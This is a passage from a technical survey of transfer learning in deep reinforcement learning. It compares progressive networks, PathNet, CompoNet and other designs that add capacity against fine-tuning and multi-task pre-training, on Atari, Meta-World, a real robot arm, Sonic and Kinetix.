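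On the Pong variants, the agent reused the features one would expect given how the game had changed. After switching from ordinary Pong to the horizontally flipped version, it reused the old convolutional features but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer, because the ball and paddle look the same when flipped but are in different positions. After switching to the zoomed version, it reused the lowest layer and learned new features in the middle of the network.

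An agent that moved from clean Pong to noisy Pong learned some new low-level features, probably because the old ones did not tolerate noise, while an agent that moved in the other direction reused all its visual features. This suggests choosing the harder visual task as the source, although the evidence is a single pair of variants.

The Atari results were less intuitive. Rusu and colleagues compared AFS with the transfer score on each target game in three-column networks. Transfer was best when the new column added its own visual features to those of the old columns. It was worst when the new column had learned no visual features and the policy depended entirely on the old convolutional layers. Transfer was also lower when the network relied very heavily on new features.

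Heavy reuse of old features can accompany poor transfer, and Rusu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is about optimisation: old features may let the agent improve quickly at first but lead it to a poor solution that small weight changes cannot improve. The second is about exploration. The old features may be good enough for a policy that scores some points, so the agent keeps collecting data with that policy and seldom meets the situations that would teach it something better. The slower policy in the three-action example had the same exploration problem.

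Rusu and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the pattern may also have a different cause. An agent that gets stuck early receives little signal for learning new visual features. Because AFS describes the network after training, heavy reliance on old features could be a result of poor learning instead of its cause. Giving the agent recordings of good play on the target game could help separate exploration from optimisation. If exploration were the obstacle, the agent should then learn the missing features.

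### Later comparisons with fine-tuning

Several later studies included progressive networks among their baselines, and the results are less favourable than those from 2016. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three sequences of tasks, with a million steps per task. Two sequences used PPO on Atari games. One consisted of ten modes of Space Invaders, which varied features such as the speed of the bombs and whether the shields moved, and the other consisted of seven modes of Freeway, which varied the traffic. The third used SAC on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as hammering a screw or closing a window.

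They measured forward transfer, which compares the agent's average success rate during training with that of an agent trained from scratch:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

*A* is the area under the pre-trained agent's learning curve, scaled so that perfect performance throughout would give 1, and $A_0$ is the same area for an agent trained from scratch. Forward transfer is 0 if pre-training makes no difference, and its maximum is 1. If the success rate averages 70% with pre-training and 40% without it, forward transfer is 0.5, because pre-training closed half of the gap between 40% and 100%. The transfer score for the same result would be 175%.

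*Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) repeated these comparisons with the same sequences. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same Atari sequences and three other sequences of ten Meta-World tasks. Each cell gives the progressive network's forward transfer, followed by that of full fine-tuning.

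| Study | Space Invaders modes | Freeway modes | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagón and colleagues | 0.10 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.64 | −0.04 / −0.21 |
| Hu and colleagues | −0.01 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.69 | −0.04 / −0.21 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.06 / 0.65 | 0.21 / 0.53 | −0.11 / −0.27 |

Fine-tuning transferred far more between modes of the same game. On Meta-World, both methods did worse than training from scratch, but progressive networks did less badly. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did well on the Atari modes because the modes have similar dynamics and goals. A fine-tuned network begins with nearly everything it needs, while a new column uses part of its million steps to learn to connect to the old ones. A separate column is an advantage when the old features are unhelpful. Meta-World also offered little to gain from transfer. Malagón and colleagues found that even fine-tuning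 from whichever earlier task helped most gave an average forward transfer of −0.06.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from 2016 on variants of Pong, also a single game, where progressive networks beat fine-tuning, 209% to 181%. The experiments differed in several ways. Rusu and colleagues drew random settings for each run and kept the best few, whereas Malagón and colleagues used the same training settings for every method. Malagón and colleagues also applied progressive networks only to the actor and restarted the critic for each task, while the 2016 columns contained both. They counted an Atari episode as a success only if its score reached 90% of the average final score across the methods, so an agent that learned steadily but stayed just below that line would have appeared to learn nothing.

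The three retests are not fully independent, because they share much of their design. All three introduced a new method and used progressive networks as a baseline, which left little incentive to tune that baseline well. Still, the gap on the Atari modes is wide and appears in every retest, so fine-tuning looks like the better choice when the source and target tasks are very similar and the only aim is to learn the target quickly.

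Progressive networks do better when the agent must also keep its old skills. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a single network on ten Meta-World tasks in a row, and it ended with an average success rate of about 4% across all ten, while a progressive network reached 62%. But researchers can also prevent forgetting by saving a copy of the fine-tuned network after each task. Malagón and colleagues found that this gave average success rates of 99% on Space Invaders and 81% on Freeway, against 71% and 47% for progressive networks. On Meta-World, the progressive network was slightly ahead, at 41% to 37%. Since saved copies also prevent forgetting, the case for progressive networks depends on whether they transfer better than fine-tuning, or at least do less damage.

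### The cost of more columns

Each new column needs lateral connections from all the older ones, so *K* columns have *K*(*K* − 1)/2 connected pairs. If all layers have the same width, each lateral weight matrix is the same size as a column's own weight matrix. The table shows the number of matrices in one layer for plain lateral connections without adapters.

| Columns | Connected pairs | Weight matrices per layer | With separate networks |
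|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 10 |

With 256 units in each layer, ten columns need about 3.6 million weights per layer, against 0.66 million for ten separate networks. Adapters do not change the trend, because although the matrix *U* stays the same size, *V* needs an input for every feature in every earlier column. With layers of equal width, ten columns with adapters use the equivalent of 64 weight matrices per layer. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of hidden units as growing linearly with the number of tasks and the number of parameters as growing quadratically.

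Acting also becomes slower. To choose an action with column 10, the agent must also run the nine older columns and all the links between them. Hu and colleagues found that the time per decision rose significantly as tasks were added. Saved copies of a fine-tuned network avoid this slowdown because the agent runs only one of them.

Much of the extra capacity may be unnecessary. Using AFS, Rusu and colleagues found that their Atari networks relied on only a fraction of the features in each new column, and that this fraction shrank as they added columns. They proposed making later columns smaller, pruning unused connections or compressing the network during training, but left this to future work. Meinert and colleagues argue that a long-lived agent needs some such mechanism because unlimited expansion only postpones the problem. They also argue that when tasks share structure, the capacity needed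 should grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

Extra columns can also make learning harder. Rusu and colleagues say a new column can ignore the old features, but it has to learn which ones to ignore while it learns the task. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) treats features from unrelated columns as noise that can slow learning or leave the agent worse off than one trained on the task alone. This risk should rise with the number of unrelated source tasks. The three- and four-column Atari networks showed no such harm on average, but they had at most three source games.

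Progressive networks also need task labels. During training, someone has to signal when a new task begins so that the old columns can be frozen and a new one added. Afterwards, someone has to specify which column chooses the actions. The guarantee against forgetting holds only if that choice is right, since a column trained on Boxing may play Pong badly.

Sun and colleagues report zero forgetting for progressive networks on Meta-World, as the design implies. Hu and colleagues report a forgetting score of 0.36 on Freeway. The frozen columns cannot have changed, so they probably tested the newest column on the older tasks. The old skills would still have been in the network, but the agent was not using them.

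These drawbacks matter most for an agent that learns a long series of tasks without being told where each begins. They matter much less when there are only two columns and the user knows which task is which, as when transferring a policy from simulation to a real robot arm.

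## Progressive networks on a real robot, and later designs that add capacity

Training a real robot arm happens in real time, can break the arm, and needs human supervision, so training in simulation first is attractive. *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (Rusu, Večerík and colleagues, 2016) used a progressive network to transfer a policy from a simulator to a real Jaco arm, which has six joints and three fingers.

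### The Jaco experiment

The agent had to move the robot's palm to a coloured target on a table. At each step it saw a 64 × 64 colour image and chose whether each arm joint and finger should turn at a fixed speed in either direction or stay still. It earned 1 point for every step with the palm within 10 cm of the target, and nothing for getting closer. An episode lasted at most 50 steps and ended early if the arm hit itself, touched the table or passed a joint limit. A good agent averaged more than 30 points.

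The task was simple, and the arm did not have to grasp or push anything. The targets all lay within an area of 40 by 30 cm, so a palm held still above the middle would have been close enough for up to a quarter of the possible positions. The simulator also modelled the arm's movements well, so the most obvious difference from reality was how the images looked.

The researchers used A3C to train the simulation column, a wide network of 299,000 parameters with a recurrent layer that gives the agent a memory of earlier images. Training ran for about 50 million steps, or more than a million episodes, and took 24 hours on a computing cluster. The researchers calculated that the same training would take 53 days on the real arm, running nonstop. At the pace of their actual robot sessions, about 60,000 steps in four hours, it would take about 139 days.

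They then froze this column, added a narrow one of about 37,000 parameters, and trained it on the real arm. In simulation, a narrow network had learned more slowly than a wide one and ended with a lower score. On the robot, however, a wider column learned no faster than the narrow one, presumably because the simulation column already supplied most of the features it needed.

On the robot, a new column's usual random first policy might never earn a reward to learn from. To avoid this, the researchers changed how they initialised the output layer, which computes

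$$\text{output} = U h^{(1)} + W h^{(2)}$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the last hidden layers of the simulation column and the robot column. They copied *U* from the output weights of the simulation column and set *W* to zero. The second term then vanishes, so for any given image the robot column starts with exactly the action probabilities of the simulation column.

The zero weights can still learn because the gradient for *W* depends on $h^{(2)}$, which is not zero since the layers below start with random weights. Those lower layers affect the output only through *W*, so they receive no gradient on the first update, but they begin to learn once *W* changes. The robot column therefore adds to the simulated policy gradually. Starting from the old policy helps only if that policy is useful on the target task. Copying the output weights of a Pong agent into a column for Boxing would give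 an arbitrary starting policy, possibly worse than random play.

On the real arm, the progressive network reached 34 points, and the fine-tuned simulation column ended with a lower score. Two networks trained from scratch, one narrow and one wide, earned no reward in the four hours. Those 60,000 steps were about 0.1% of what the simulation column needed, so their failure is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how they would do with more time. The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative because both agents began with the same policy, so the gap between them must have arisen during training on the robot.

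A few robot runs cannot show whether that gap is reliable, so Rusu and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulation. They made small and large changes to the colours and to the camera angle, and trained 300 networks for each of the four changes, varying the random seed, learning rate and entropy bonus. Progressive networks reached higher final scores than fine-tuning under all four changes and depended less on the training settings. A plausible reason is that too high a learning rate can destroy the features of a fine-tuned network but cannot alter the frozen simulation column. This robustness matters on a robot, where researchers cannot try hundreds of settings.

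This ranking is the reverse of the one on modes of Space Invaders and Freeway. The copied output layer may explain part of the difference, because the progressive columns in those tests started without a working policy. It cannot explain all of the difference, because the fine-tuned networks in those tests also started with new output layers.

### Adding joint positions as an input

Columns can also take different inputs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a robot column on the same reaching task with 18 extra inputs, the angle and velocity of each joint and finger. They then added a third column that received only these inputs directly and got visual information through lateral connections from the older columns.

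The new task was to follow a target that a motorised pulley dragged across the table, reversing direction at random. An agent that went straight from simulation to the moving target needed about 50,000 steps, or four hours, to reach full performance. An agent that had first learned the fixed-target task on the robot reached full performance almost immediately with its third column. But the comparison counts only the time spent training on the moving target and leaves out the robot time spent on the fixed one. It supports learning in stages when the fixed-target task is worth learning anyway, but does not show that doing so saves robot time overall.

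Rusu and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning cannot accommodate a new kind of input applies only to an unchanged network. A researcher can add input connections with zero weights to a trained network, much as this study did at the output. Later robotics work continued to use progressive networks. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026) lists uses including another transfer from simulation to reality with model-free reinforcement learning, and handling objects of different sizes within a robot hand.

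### PathNet

Progressive networks connect every old column to the new one, and training determines which connections matter. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) instead searched for the parts of the network worth using. Its Atari network had four layers of ten small modules each, and a path could typically use up to four modules per layer.

Each of A3C's 64 parallel workers received its own path and trained only the modules on it. After some episodes, the worker compared its total reward with those of other workers chosen at random. If any of them had done better, the worker copied the best path among them with small random changes. Gradient descent trained the weights, while this evolutionary search chose which weights to train.

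At the end of the source task, the researchers froze the modules on the best path and gave all the others new random weights. A new set of random paths then evolved on the target task, with the frozen path always contributing to the output. Without the reset, transfer was no better than fine-tuning.

The total size of a PathNet stays fixed, but its free capacity shrinks as paths are frozen. If each path uses four of the ten modules in every layer, freezing two paths that share no modules leaves two free modules per layer. A long sequence of tasks would need heavy reuse of frozen modules or a larger network.

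Fernando and colleagues tested PathNet on the three source games and 12 target games of the original progressive network experiments. The area under the learning curve averaged 1.33 times that of training from scratch for PathNet and 1.16 times for fine-tuning. Much of the gain in both averages comes from one pair, River Raid to Robotank, where PathNet scored 6.86 and fine-tuning 4.75. Over all 36 pairs, the median was about 1.14 for PathNet and 1.02 for fine-tuning. PathNet had positive transfer on 24 pairs and fine-tuning on 19. On Star Gunner, every source game caused negative transfer with both methods, although Actor-Mimic had made large gains there after pre-training on 13 games.

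The comparison favours PathNet because the researchers tried 243 settings for it and only 45 for each control, then reported the best run for each. More tries give a higher maximum even when two methods are equally good.

Across six transfers between three 3D mazes, PathNet averaged 1.26 and fine-tuning 1.00. PathNet's whole gain came from one transfer that scored 2.95, and the other five averaged 0.93. PathNet also beat the ordinary network on two of the three mazes when both were trained from scratch, by 10% and 25%, so part of its advantage there came from the architecture, as with the random columns in the earlier maze tests.

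### Self-composing policies

Malagón and colleagues proposed CompoNet, which adds one module per task and freezes the earlier ones. The new module receives the earlier policies' outputs instead of their hidden features. For each state, these outputs are action probabilities or, for a robot, joint movements. The new module combines them in three steps.

1. An attention head, a component that learns how much weight to give each of its inputs, forms a weighted average of the old policies' outputs. The weights depend on the state.
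2. A second attention head gathers information from the old outputs and from that average.
3. A small network, the internal policy, takes this information and the state, and computes a correction, which the module adds to the average.

If an old policy already solves the task, the module can give it all the weight and make no correction. If no old policy helps, the internal policy can override the average. The researchers tested both cases on Space Invaders. When one of five frozen modules already knew the target task and the others produced random outputs, the agent soon relied on the useful one and learned much faster than from scratch. When all five produced random outputs, it learned about as fast as from scratch. An informative module still helped when the researchers placed it among 511 random ones.

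The number of parameters grows linearly with the number of tasks because every module has the same size. Each earlier module also passes on only a short list of numbers, such as six for the six actions of Space Invaders, whereas a progressive network passes on hundreds of features per layer. Choosing an action still requires running every module. In theory the computation this takes grows quadratically with the number of tasks, although the measured time rose much more slowly up to 300 tasks.

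In the image-based games, each new module also had its own image encoder, which started from the previous module's weights. CompoNet therefore includes some fine-tuning, which may account for part of its lead over progressive networks in those games.

### Weight changes, masks and low-rank updates

Several newer designs store each task as a modification of one network. Hu and colleagues freeze the weights learned on the first task and represent each later task as a vector of changes to them:

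$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j<k} \alpha_j v_j + v_k$$

The agent learns the new vector $v_k$, which starts at zero, and the weights α, which add up to 1 and set how much of each old vector to reuse. It therefore starts with the base policy plus a mixture of the old vectors. When the store exceeds a limit, five vectors for the Atari games and eight for Meta-World, the method averages the two most similar. This keeps memory and decision time almost constant, but averaging alters the stored skills, so the method loses the progressive network's guarantee against forgetting.

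Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, keep all the network's weights fixed and learn a mask for each task, which switches individual weights on or off. They start each new mask by combining old ones from tasks whose states, actions and rewards resemble those seen so far in the new task. Storage grows by one mask per task, and limiting mask scores to three values cuts each mask's size sixteenfold. On a sequence of decision-tree tasks with rare rewards, forward transfer was 0.94 with masks chosen by similarity and 0.13 with the same number chosen at random. On a sequence of grid mazes, the figures were 0.54 and 0.08.

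He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Humanoid Motion Learning*, return to adding columns. They used PPO to teach a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid six kinds of movement in turn, from walking to getting up after a fall. Each new column starts as a copy of the one whose movements are most similar. The copied weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-16 update has 16,384 parameters, against 262,144 for the full matrix. The best version trained 218,000 parameters instead of 2.4 million and had an average success rate of 94.5%, against 93.8% for full training of the copied columns. This difference is well within the variation in either figure.

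The humanoid study reports forward transfer of 0.125, against 0.079 for the best system that fine-tuned a single network. It defines forward transfer as the success rate on a new skill before training on it, minus the success rate of a policy trained only on that skill. This measures zero-shot performance, so the numbers cannot be compared with those of the other studies. They are also hard to interpret, because the study lists 100% success for its policy under single-skill training, which would make a positive value impossible.

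The researchers trained one ordinary network to imitate the columns and ran it on the real robot, where it completed about 90% of 300 attempts at 30 movements. This kind of imitation avoids the need to run many columns after deployment.

### A pre-trained block inside a new network

*Experience-Efficient Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Pre-Training* (Yang, 2025) introduces PPOPT, which adds a few new layers around a pre-trained network. PPOPT first uses PPO to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart in simulation, which takes little compute. It then places this whole network between new input and output layers that match the target task. All the layers continue to train, but the pre-trained block's learning rate is a third of the new layers' rate on one target task and a thirtieth on the other. Yang discards the pre-trained critic because rewards differ so much between tasks.

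The target tasks were balancing two linked poles and making a one-legged figure hop. Over 200 episodes and five runs each, PPOPT earned more reward than PPO from scratch and learned more steadily. A model-based method, which also learns to predict how the environment responds, did better than both but took 1,307 seconds on the hopping task, compared with 45 seconds for PPOPT.

These results are weak evidence for transfer. Yang tested neither fine-tuning nor the same enlarged network with a randomly initialized middle block, so the gain could come from the extra layers or the slower learning rate. The comparison also does not count the 600 episodes of pre-training, three times as many as the agents had on the target task.

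The design also has a bottleneck because the cart has a single control, so the pre-trained block outputs only one number for each state. The new output layers must compute the commands for all three joints of the hopping figure from that number, so the network cannot represent a policy that moves the joints independently. Removing the block's output layer and connecting the new layers to its 128 hidden units would avoid this.

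### Added capacity against plain fine-tuning

The table gives forward transfer in the three studies that compared several of these designs under PPO or SAC. As before, a score of 0 means no difference from training from scratch, and 1 is the maximum.

| Study and tasks | Fine-tuning | Progressive network | CompoNet | Weight-change vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagón and colleagues, Space Invaders | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.74 | – |
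| Malagón and colleagues, Freeway | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.80 | – |
| Malagón and colleagues, Meta-World | −0.21 | −0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, Space Invaders | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Hu and colleagues, Freeway | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Hu and colleagues, Meta-World | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Nath and colleagues, decision trees | 0.22 | – | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Nath and colleagues, grid mazes | 0.10 | – | −0.85 | −0.21 |
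| Nath and colleagues, Meta-World | −7.12 | −0.31 | – | −2.12 |

Newer designs with added capacity still beat plain fine-tuning in most of these tests, but usually only slightly when the tasks are modes of one game. CompoNet's lead on Freeway shrank from 0.80 against 0.64 to 0.71 against 0.69 when Hu and colleagues repeated the test. On Meta-World, added capacity mainly avoided harm in the first two studies, where no design gained more than 0.01 over training from scratch.

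The advantage also depends on the tasks. CompoNet did well on the decision trees and badly on the grid mazes, where fine-tuning did better. Malagón et al. and Hu et al. each reported that their own new method had the highest forward transfer of all the pre-trained agents on every test, so results for a method in someone else's study are more trustworthy. The new method of Nath et al. came first only on the grid mazes.

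The extreme values in the last row are largely due to the formula for forward transfer, which divides by the room for improvement over training from scratch and so has no lower limit. If an agent trained from scratch has an area of 0.95 and the pre-trained agent 0.55, forward transfer is −8. One such task can dominate an average, and the uncertainty around −7.12 runs from about −20 to 0. The areas themselves differ much less, at 0.41 for training from scratch and 0.34 for both fine-tuning and progressive networks. The best method, which learned for each layer how to combine old masks with a new one, reached an area of 0.53 and a forward transfer of 0.12.

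Sun and colleagues address the risk that transfer harms learning without adding a column for each task. Their agent briefly tries three starting points on a new task: the network from the previous task, a second network that combines the skills from all earlier tasks, and random weights. It then continues with the one that earns the most reward. This guards against a clearly bad start, but early reward can be a poor guide to later learning, as in the three-action example.

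The case for extra capacity may be weaker in large pre-trained models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. Fine-tuning one such model on a series of tasks worked about as well as methods that reserve separate parameters for each task, and performance on earlier tasks dropped little. The Atari and Meta-World agents were small networks that had seen only a few earlier tasks, so training on a new task was more likely to overwrite old features.

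## Training one policy on many tasks and then fine-tuning it

Progressive networks and their successors learn source tasks one after another, and much of their design serves to preserve what they learned on earlier tasks. Joint training instead trains a single policy on all the source tasks at once. Every task stays in the training data throughout pre-training, so the policy is unlikely to forget any of them. Researchers then fine-tune the same weights on a new task, usually with the same algorithm.

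### How one policy learns many tasks

With *N* source tasks, joint training maximises the average of their expected returns, so its gradient is the average of the separate gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the policy gradient on task *i*. In practice, many workers run the same policy, each on one task, and the algorithm averages their gradients before it updates the shared weights. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) explains that IMPALA needs almost no adjustment beyond giving the actors different environments, because the central learner already collects experience from all of them.

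Averaging gradients across tasks favours changes that help several of them. If two tasks have gradients of 0.6 and 0.4 for some weight, the weight moves as if the gradient were 0.5. If the gradients are 0.6 and −0.6, they cancel and the weight stays where it is, although training on either task alone would move it. This cancelling is one form of interference, in which tasks hinder each other's learning. Changes that remain after averaging are more likely to be useful on a new task, which is the reason to expect transfer.

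The average treats tasks equally only if their gradients are of similar size, and they rarely are. According to *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, the size of a task's updates depends on the scale of its rewards, how rare they are, and how well the agent already plays. If one game gives 100 points where another gives 1, its advantages are about 100 times as large. The agent's skill matters for the same reason as in the two-action example, where the gradient was *p*(1 − *p*). A task the agent solves half the time has a gradient of 0.25, and one it solves 1% of the time has a gradient of about 0.01, so the half-solved task has about 25 times as much effect on the shared weights. PopArt normalises each task's returns so that no task dominates through the scale of its rewards. This does not help with a task on which the agent has never earned a reward.

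Interference can be severe when the tasks have little in common. Espeholt and colleagues trained one IMPALA policy on 57 Atari games and scored it on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Its median score was 59.7% and its mean was 177%, while networks of the same kind trained separately on each game had a mean of 958%. However, joint training made learning more data-efficient on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. Much of the difference is probably because the DeepMind Lab tasks share a viewpoint and controls, while Atari games differ in both appearance and rules.

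These figures measure performance on the source tasks. A policy that plays its source games badly may still be a good starting point for learning a new game, and testing this requires fine-tuning it on unseen tasks.

### Sonic the Hedgehog

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a benchmark from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. They wanted many similar tasks because they suspected that Atari games were too different from one another for transfer to bring large gains. The benchmark has 58 levels, each one "act" of a themed "zone". They picked 11 zones at random and held out one act from each for testing. The other 47 levels were for training and included the remaining acts of those 11 zones, which mostly have the same objects and textures as the test acts but a different layout.

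The agent sees the screen, presses one of seven button combinations, and earns reward for moving right. Reaching the end is worth 9,000 points on every level, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed, so no level dominates joint training because it is longer. Some levels require the player to go left for a while, and in part of Labyrinth Zone Act 2 this detour takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. Nichol and colleagues rewarded their agents only for getting further right than they had been in that episode. Going back therefore did not reduce their reward, but the reward did not indicate when to do so.

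An agent may use the training levels without limit and then gets one million steps on each test level, about 18.5 hours of game time. Its score is the average reward per episode over those steps. This is much like the area under a learning curve, so the ratio of two scores is close to a transfer score.

For pre-training, 188 workers (four per training level) played with one PPO policy and averaged their gradients at every step. The researchers then fine-tuned this policy separately on each test level, with the same settings as for PPO from scratch. They pre-trained and fine-tuned Rainbow in an equivalent way. The table gives averages over the 11 test levels.

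| Algorithm | Score from scratch | Score after joint training | Ratio | Final score from scratch | Final score after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 | 210% | 1,755 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 | 108% | 3,706 | 3,704 |

Joint training doubled PPO's score. Rainbow gained much less, and its final score did not change. One likely reason is that Rainbow did worse in joint training itself, ending with an average of 3,152 on the training levels, compared with 5,084 for PPO. This comparison alone does not establish that policy-gradient agents transfer better than value-based ones.

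PPO also had more room to improve. It ran with a single worker and collected 8,192 steps before each round of updates, so a million steps gave it only about 122 batches. An episode can last 4,500 steps, so some batches may have held only two or three attempts at the level. With so few updates, the result depends heavily on the starting policy. JERK, a simple script that ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have worked best, scored 1,904 and beat PPO trained from scratch. The best pre-trained agent was only 14% ahead of Rainbow trained from scratch, and Nichol and colleagues say their best results with transfer are not much better than their best without it. Human players, after two hours on the training levels, averaged 7,438 during an hour on each test level.

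The gains from joint training varied greatly between levels. The last column of the next table gives the joint policy's scores on the training acts from the same zone.

| Test level | PPO from scratch | PPO after joint training | Ratio | Joint policy on the zone's training acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Hill, Act 2 | 2,478 | 8,769 | 354% | 7,116 and 9,879 |
| Casino Night, Act 2 | 2,518 | 5,410 | 215% | 9,379 |
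| Hill Top, Act 2 | 2,408 | 4,290 | 178% | 4,074 |
| Angel Island, Act 2 | 1,491 | 3,283 | 220% | 9,668 |
| Spring Yard, Act 1 | 564 | 2,993 | 530% | 9,307 and 2,608 |
| Lava Reef, Act 1 | 886 | 2,409 | 272% | 2,155 |
| Scrap Brain, Act 1 | 1,162 | 1,635 | 141% | 1,404 |
| Flying Battery, Act 2 | 1,106 | 1,513 | 137% | 1,642 |
| Star Light, Act 3 | 2,134 | 1,445 | 68% | 6,364 and 8,336 |
| Metropolis, Act 3 | 1,008 | 1,410 | 140% | 1,103 and 6,667 |
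| Hydrocity, Act 1 | 623 | 1,250 | 201% | 4,757 |

Pre-training helped on 10 of the 11 levels. Green Hill accounts for about a third of the total gain, and without it the overall ratio would be 184%. Gains in points were mostly larger in zones where the joint policy had learned to play the other acts well, as one would expect if it was reusing what it had learned about the zone.

Star Light is the exception. The joint policy did well on two of its acts, but on the third it started worse and at first learned more slowly than an agent starting from random weights. It had caught up by the end of the million steps (2,637 against 2,519). The poor start may well have come from a strong preference for actions that worked on the first two acts but not on the third, although Nichol and colleagues did not investigate this.

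Nichol and colleagues also saved the joint policy at intervals during pre-training and tested each version on the held-out levels, both before and after fine-tuning. Zero-shot performance hardly rose after the first few million steps. The score after fine-tuning kept rising until about 50 million steps, or roughly a million per training level, and then stopped improving even though the policy was still getting better at the training levels. They interpret this as the point where the policy began to overfit.

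So for tens of millions of steps, pre-training made the policy a better starting point for fine-tuning without improving its zero-shot play on unseen levels. Using zero-shot scores to decide when to stop pre-training would have ended it much too early, and using scores on the training levels would have ended it too late. This may be partly because finishing a Sonic level requires memorising some of its layout. Joint training cannot teach the layout of an unseen level, but it can teach features and movements that help the policy learn that layout faster.

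### Variants of one Atari game

Many Atari 2600 games have built-in modes and difficulty settings. Rusu and colleagues, who studied transfer between these variants in 2022, describe how the games' designers combined small changes to the basic game to make it progressively harder for human players. The variants of a game share most of their graphics and rules, so training on them jointly should cause far less interference than training jointly on 57 different games.

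Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of variety in pre-training. They pre-trained an IMPALA agent on several variants of one game and fine-tuned it on variants it had never seen. They changed the number of pre-training variants but kept the total amount of data fixed, so an agent with more variants trained less on each. With 200 million frames in total, for example, an agent could train for 100 million on each of two variants or 10 million on each of twenty.

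Agents trained on more variants generalised better, even though all the agents had seen the same amount of data, so extra pre-training does not explain the difference. This also fits the poor results in 2016 from reusing fixed features learned on a single game, since an agent that practises many versions has to use features that work in all of them.

The advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which is more than a month of continuous play at the console's normal speed. An earlier version of the work, *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the advantage could be even larger after fine-tuning than in zero-shot tests. It concluded that performance after fine-tuning might be the better measure of generalisation. The Sonic experiment also supports this, since the starting point for fine-tuning improved while zero-shot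 scores did not change.

A gain that lasts this long is hard to explain as a head start, because an agent trained from scratch has plenty of time in 200 million frames to discover the basic moves. Taiga and colleagues therefore suggest that the gain comes from the learned representation, the features that the network computes from the screen. This is consistent with the limit that Ye and colleagues proved on the benefit of pre-training, because their limit concerns training that continues indefinitely. The result does suggest that a network learning Atari games can train for a very long time before that limit applies.

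Taiga and colleagues chose variants of one game to keep interference low, so their result supports pre-training on a variety of closely related tasks but doesn't show whether adding unrelated games would help. Malagón and colleagues got good results from plain fine-tuning between modes of Space Invaders and Freeway, which suggests that such variants are among the easiest cases for transfer.

### Billions of steps on random physics tasks

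People designed all the Sonic levels and Atari variants, which limits their number. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) generated tens of millions of training tasks automatically. Each task is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for touching red. With different shapes, the same rules can produce a walking robot, a lunar lander or a pinball machine.

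The goal never changes, so the network's inputs and outputs keep the same format. The policy receives a list of the objects in the scene with their positions, speeds and other properties, and processes it with a transformer, which can handle lists of different lengths. The whole policy can therefore move to a new task without a new output layer, so it starts with the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

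The generator discards any random level that the agent would solve by doing nothing, but it has no practical way to recognise impossible ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore chose levels by "learnability", *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on the level. During training, the agent regularly plays 12,288 random levels, then trains on the 1,024 with the highest learnability until the next selection.

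Learnability has the same formula as the policy gradient in the two-action example. It is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves and largest for levels it solves half the time, so the procedure selects levels where the gradient tends to be largest. An agent trained on large levels without this selection scored worse on the test levels than a random policy.

Matthews and colleagues trained PPO for 5 billion steps, 100 times the amount that was useful in the Sonic experiment. A billion steps on medium-sized levels took about 9 hours on one GPU, so a full run would take about two days. They tested the agents on 74 levels they had designed by hand in three sizes. Without further training (zero-shot), the agents solved most of the small levels and some medium ones. On large levels, the zero-shot score rose slowly and unevenly during pre-training.

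Matthews and colleagues then gave an agent trained on medium-sized random levels a limited number of steps on each large hand-made level, and compared it with a new agent trained only on that level. Over the whole set of large levels, the pre-trained agent needed far fewer steps to reach a given success rate. The researchers show separate learning curves for four levels, with five runs of each agent, and fine-tuning did far better than training from scratch on three of them. Two of these three are hard versions of standard tasks in which a one-legged or two-legged figure must move forward. The pre-trained agent could not solve either task before fine-tuning, but fine-tuned agents could complete both consistently, unlike agents trained from scratch.

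On the fourth, Thruster-Large-Obstacles, fine-tuning was slower. Matthews and colleagues do not explain why, but another of their results may help explain it. On a medium-sized level that tests thruster control, the agent's zero-shot success fell as pre-training continued, which they consider a possible sign of bias in the training levels. If the agent learned poor thruster habits from the random levels, fine-tuning would first have to undo them.

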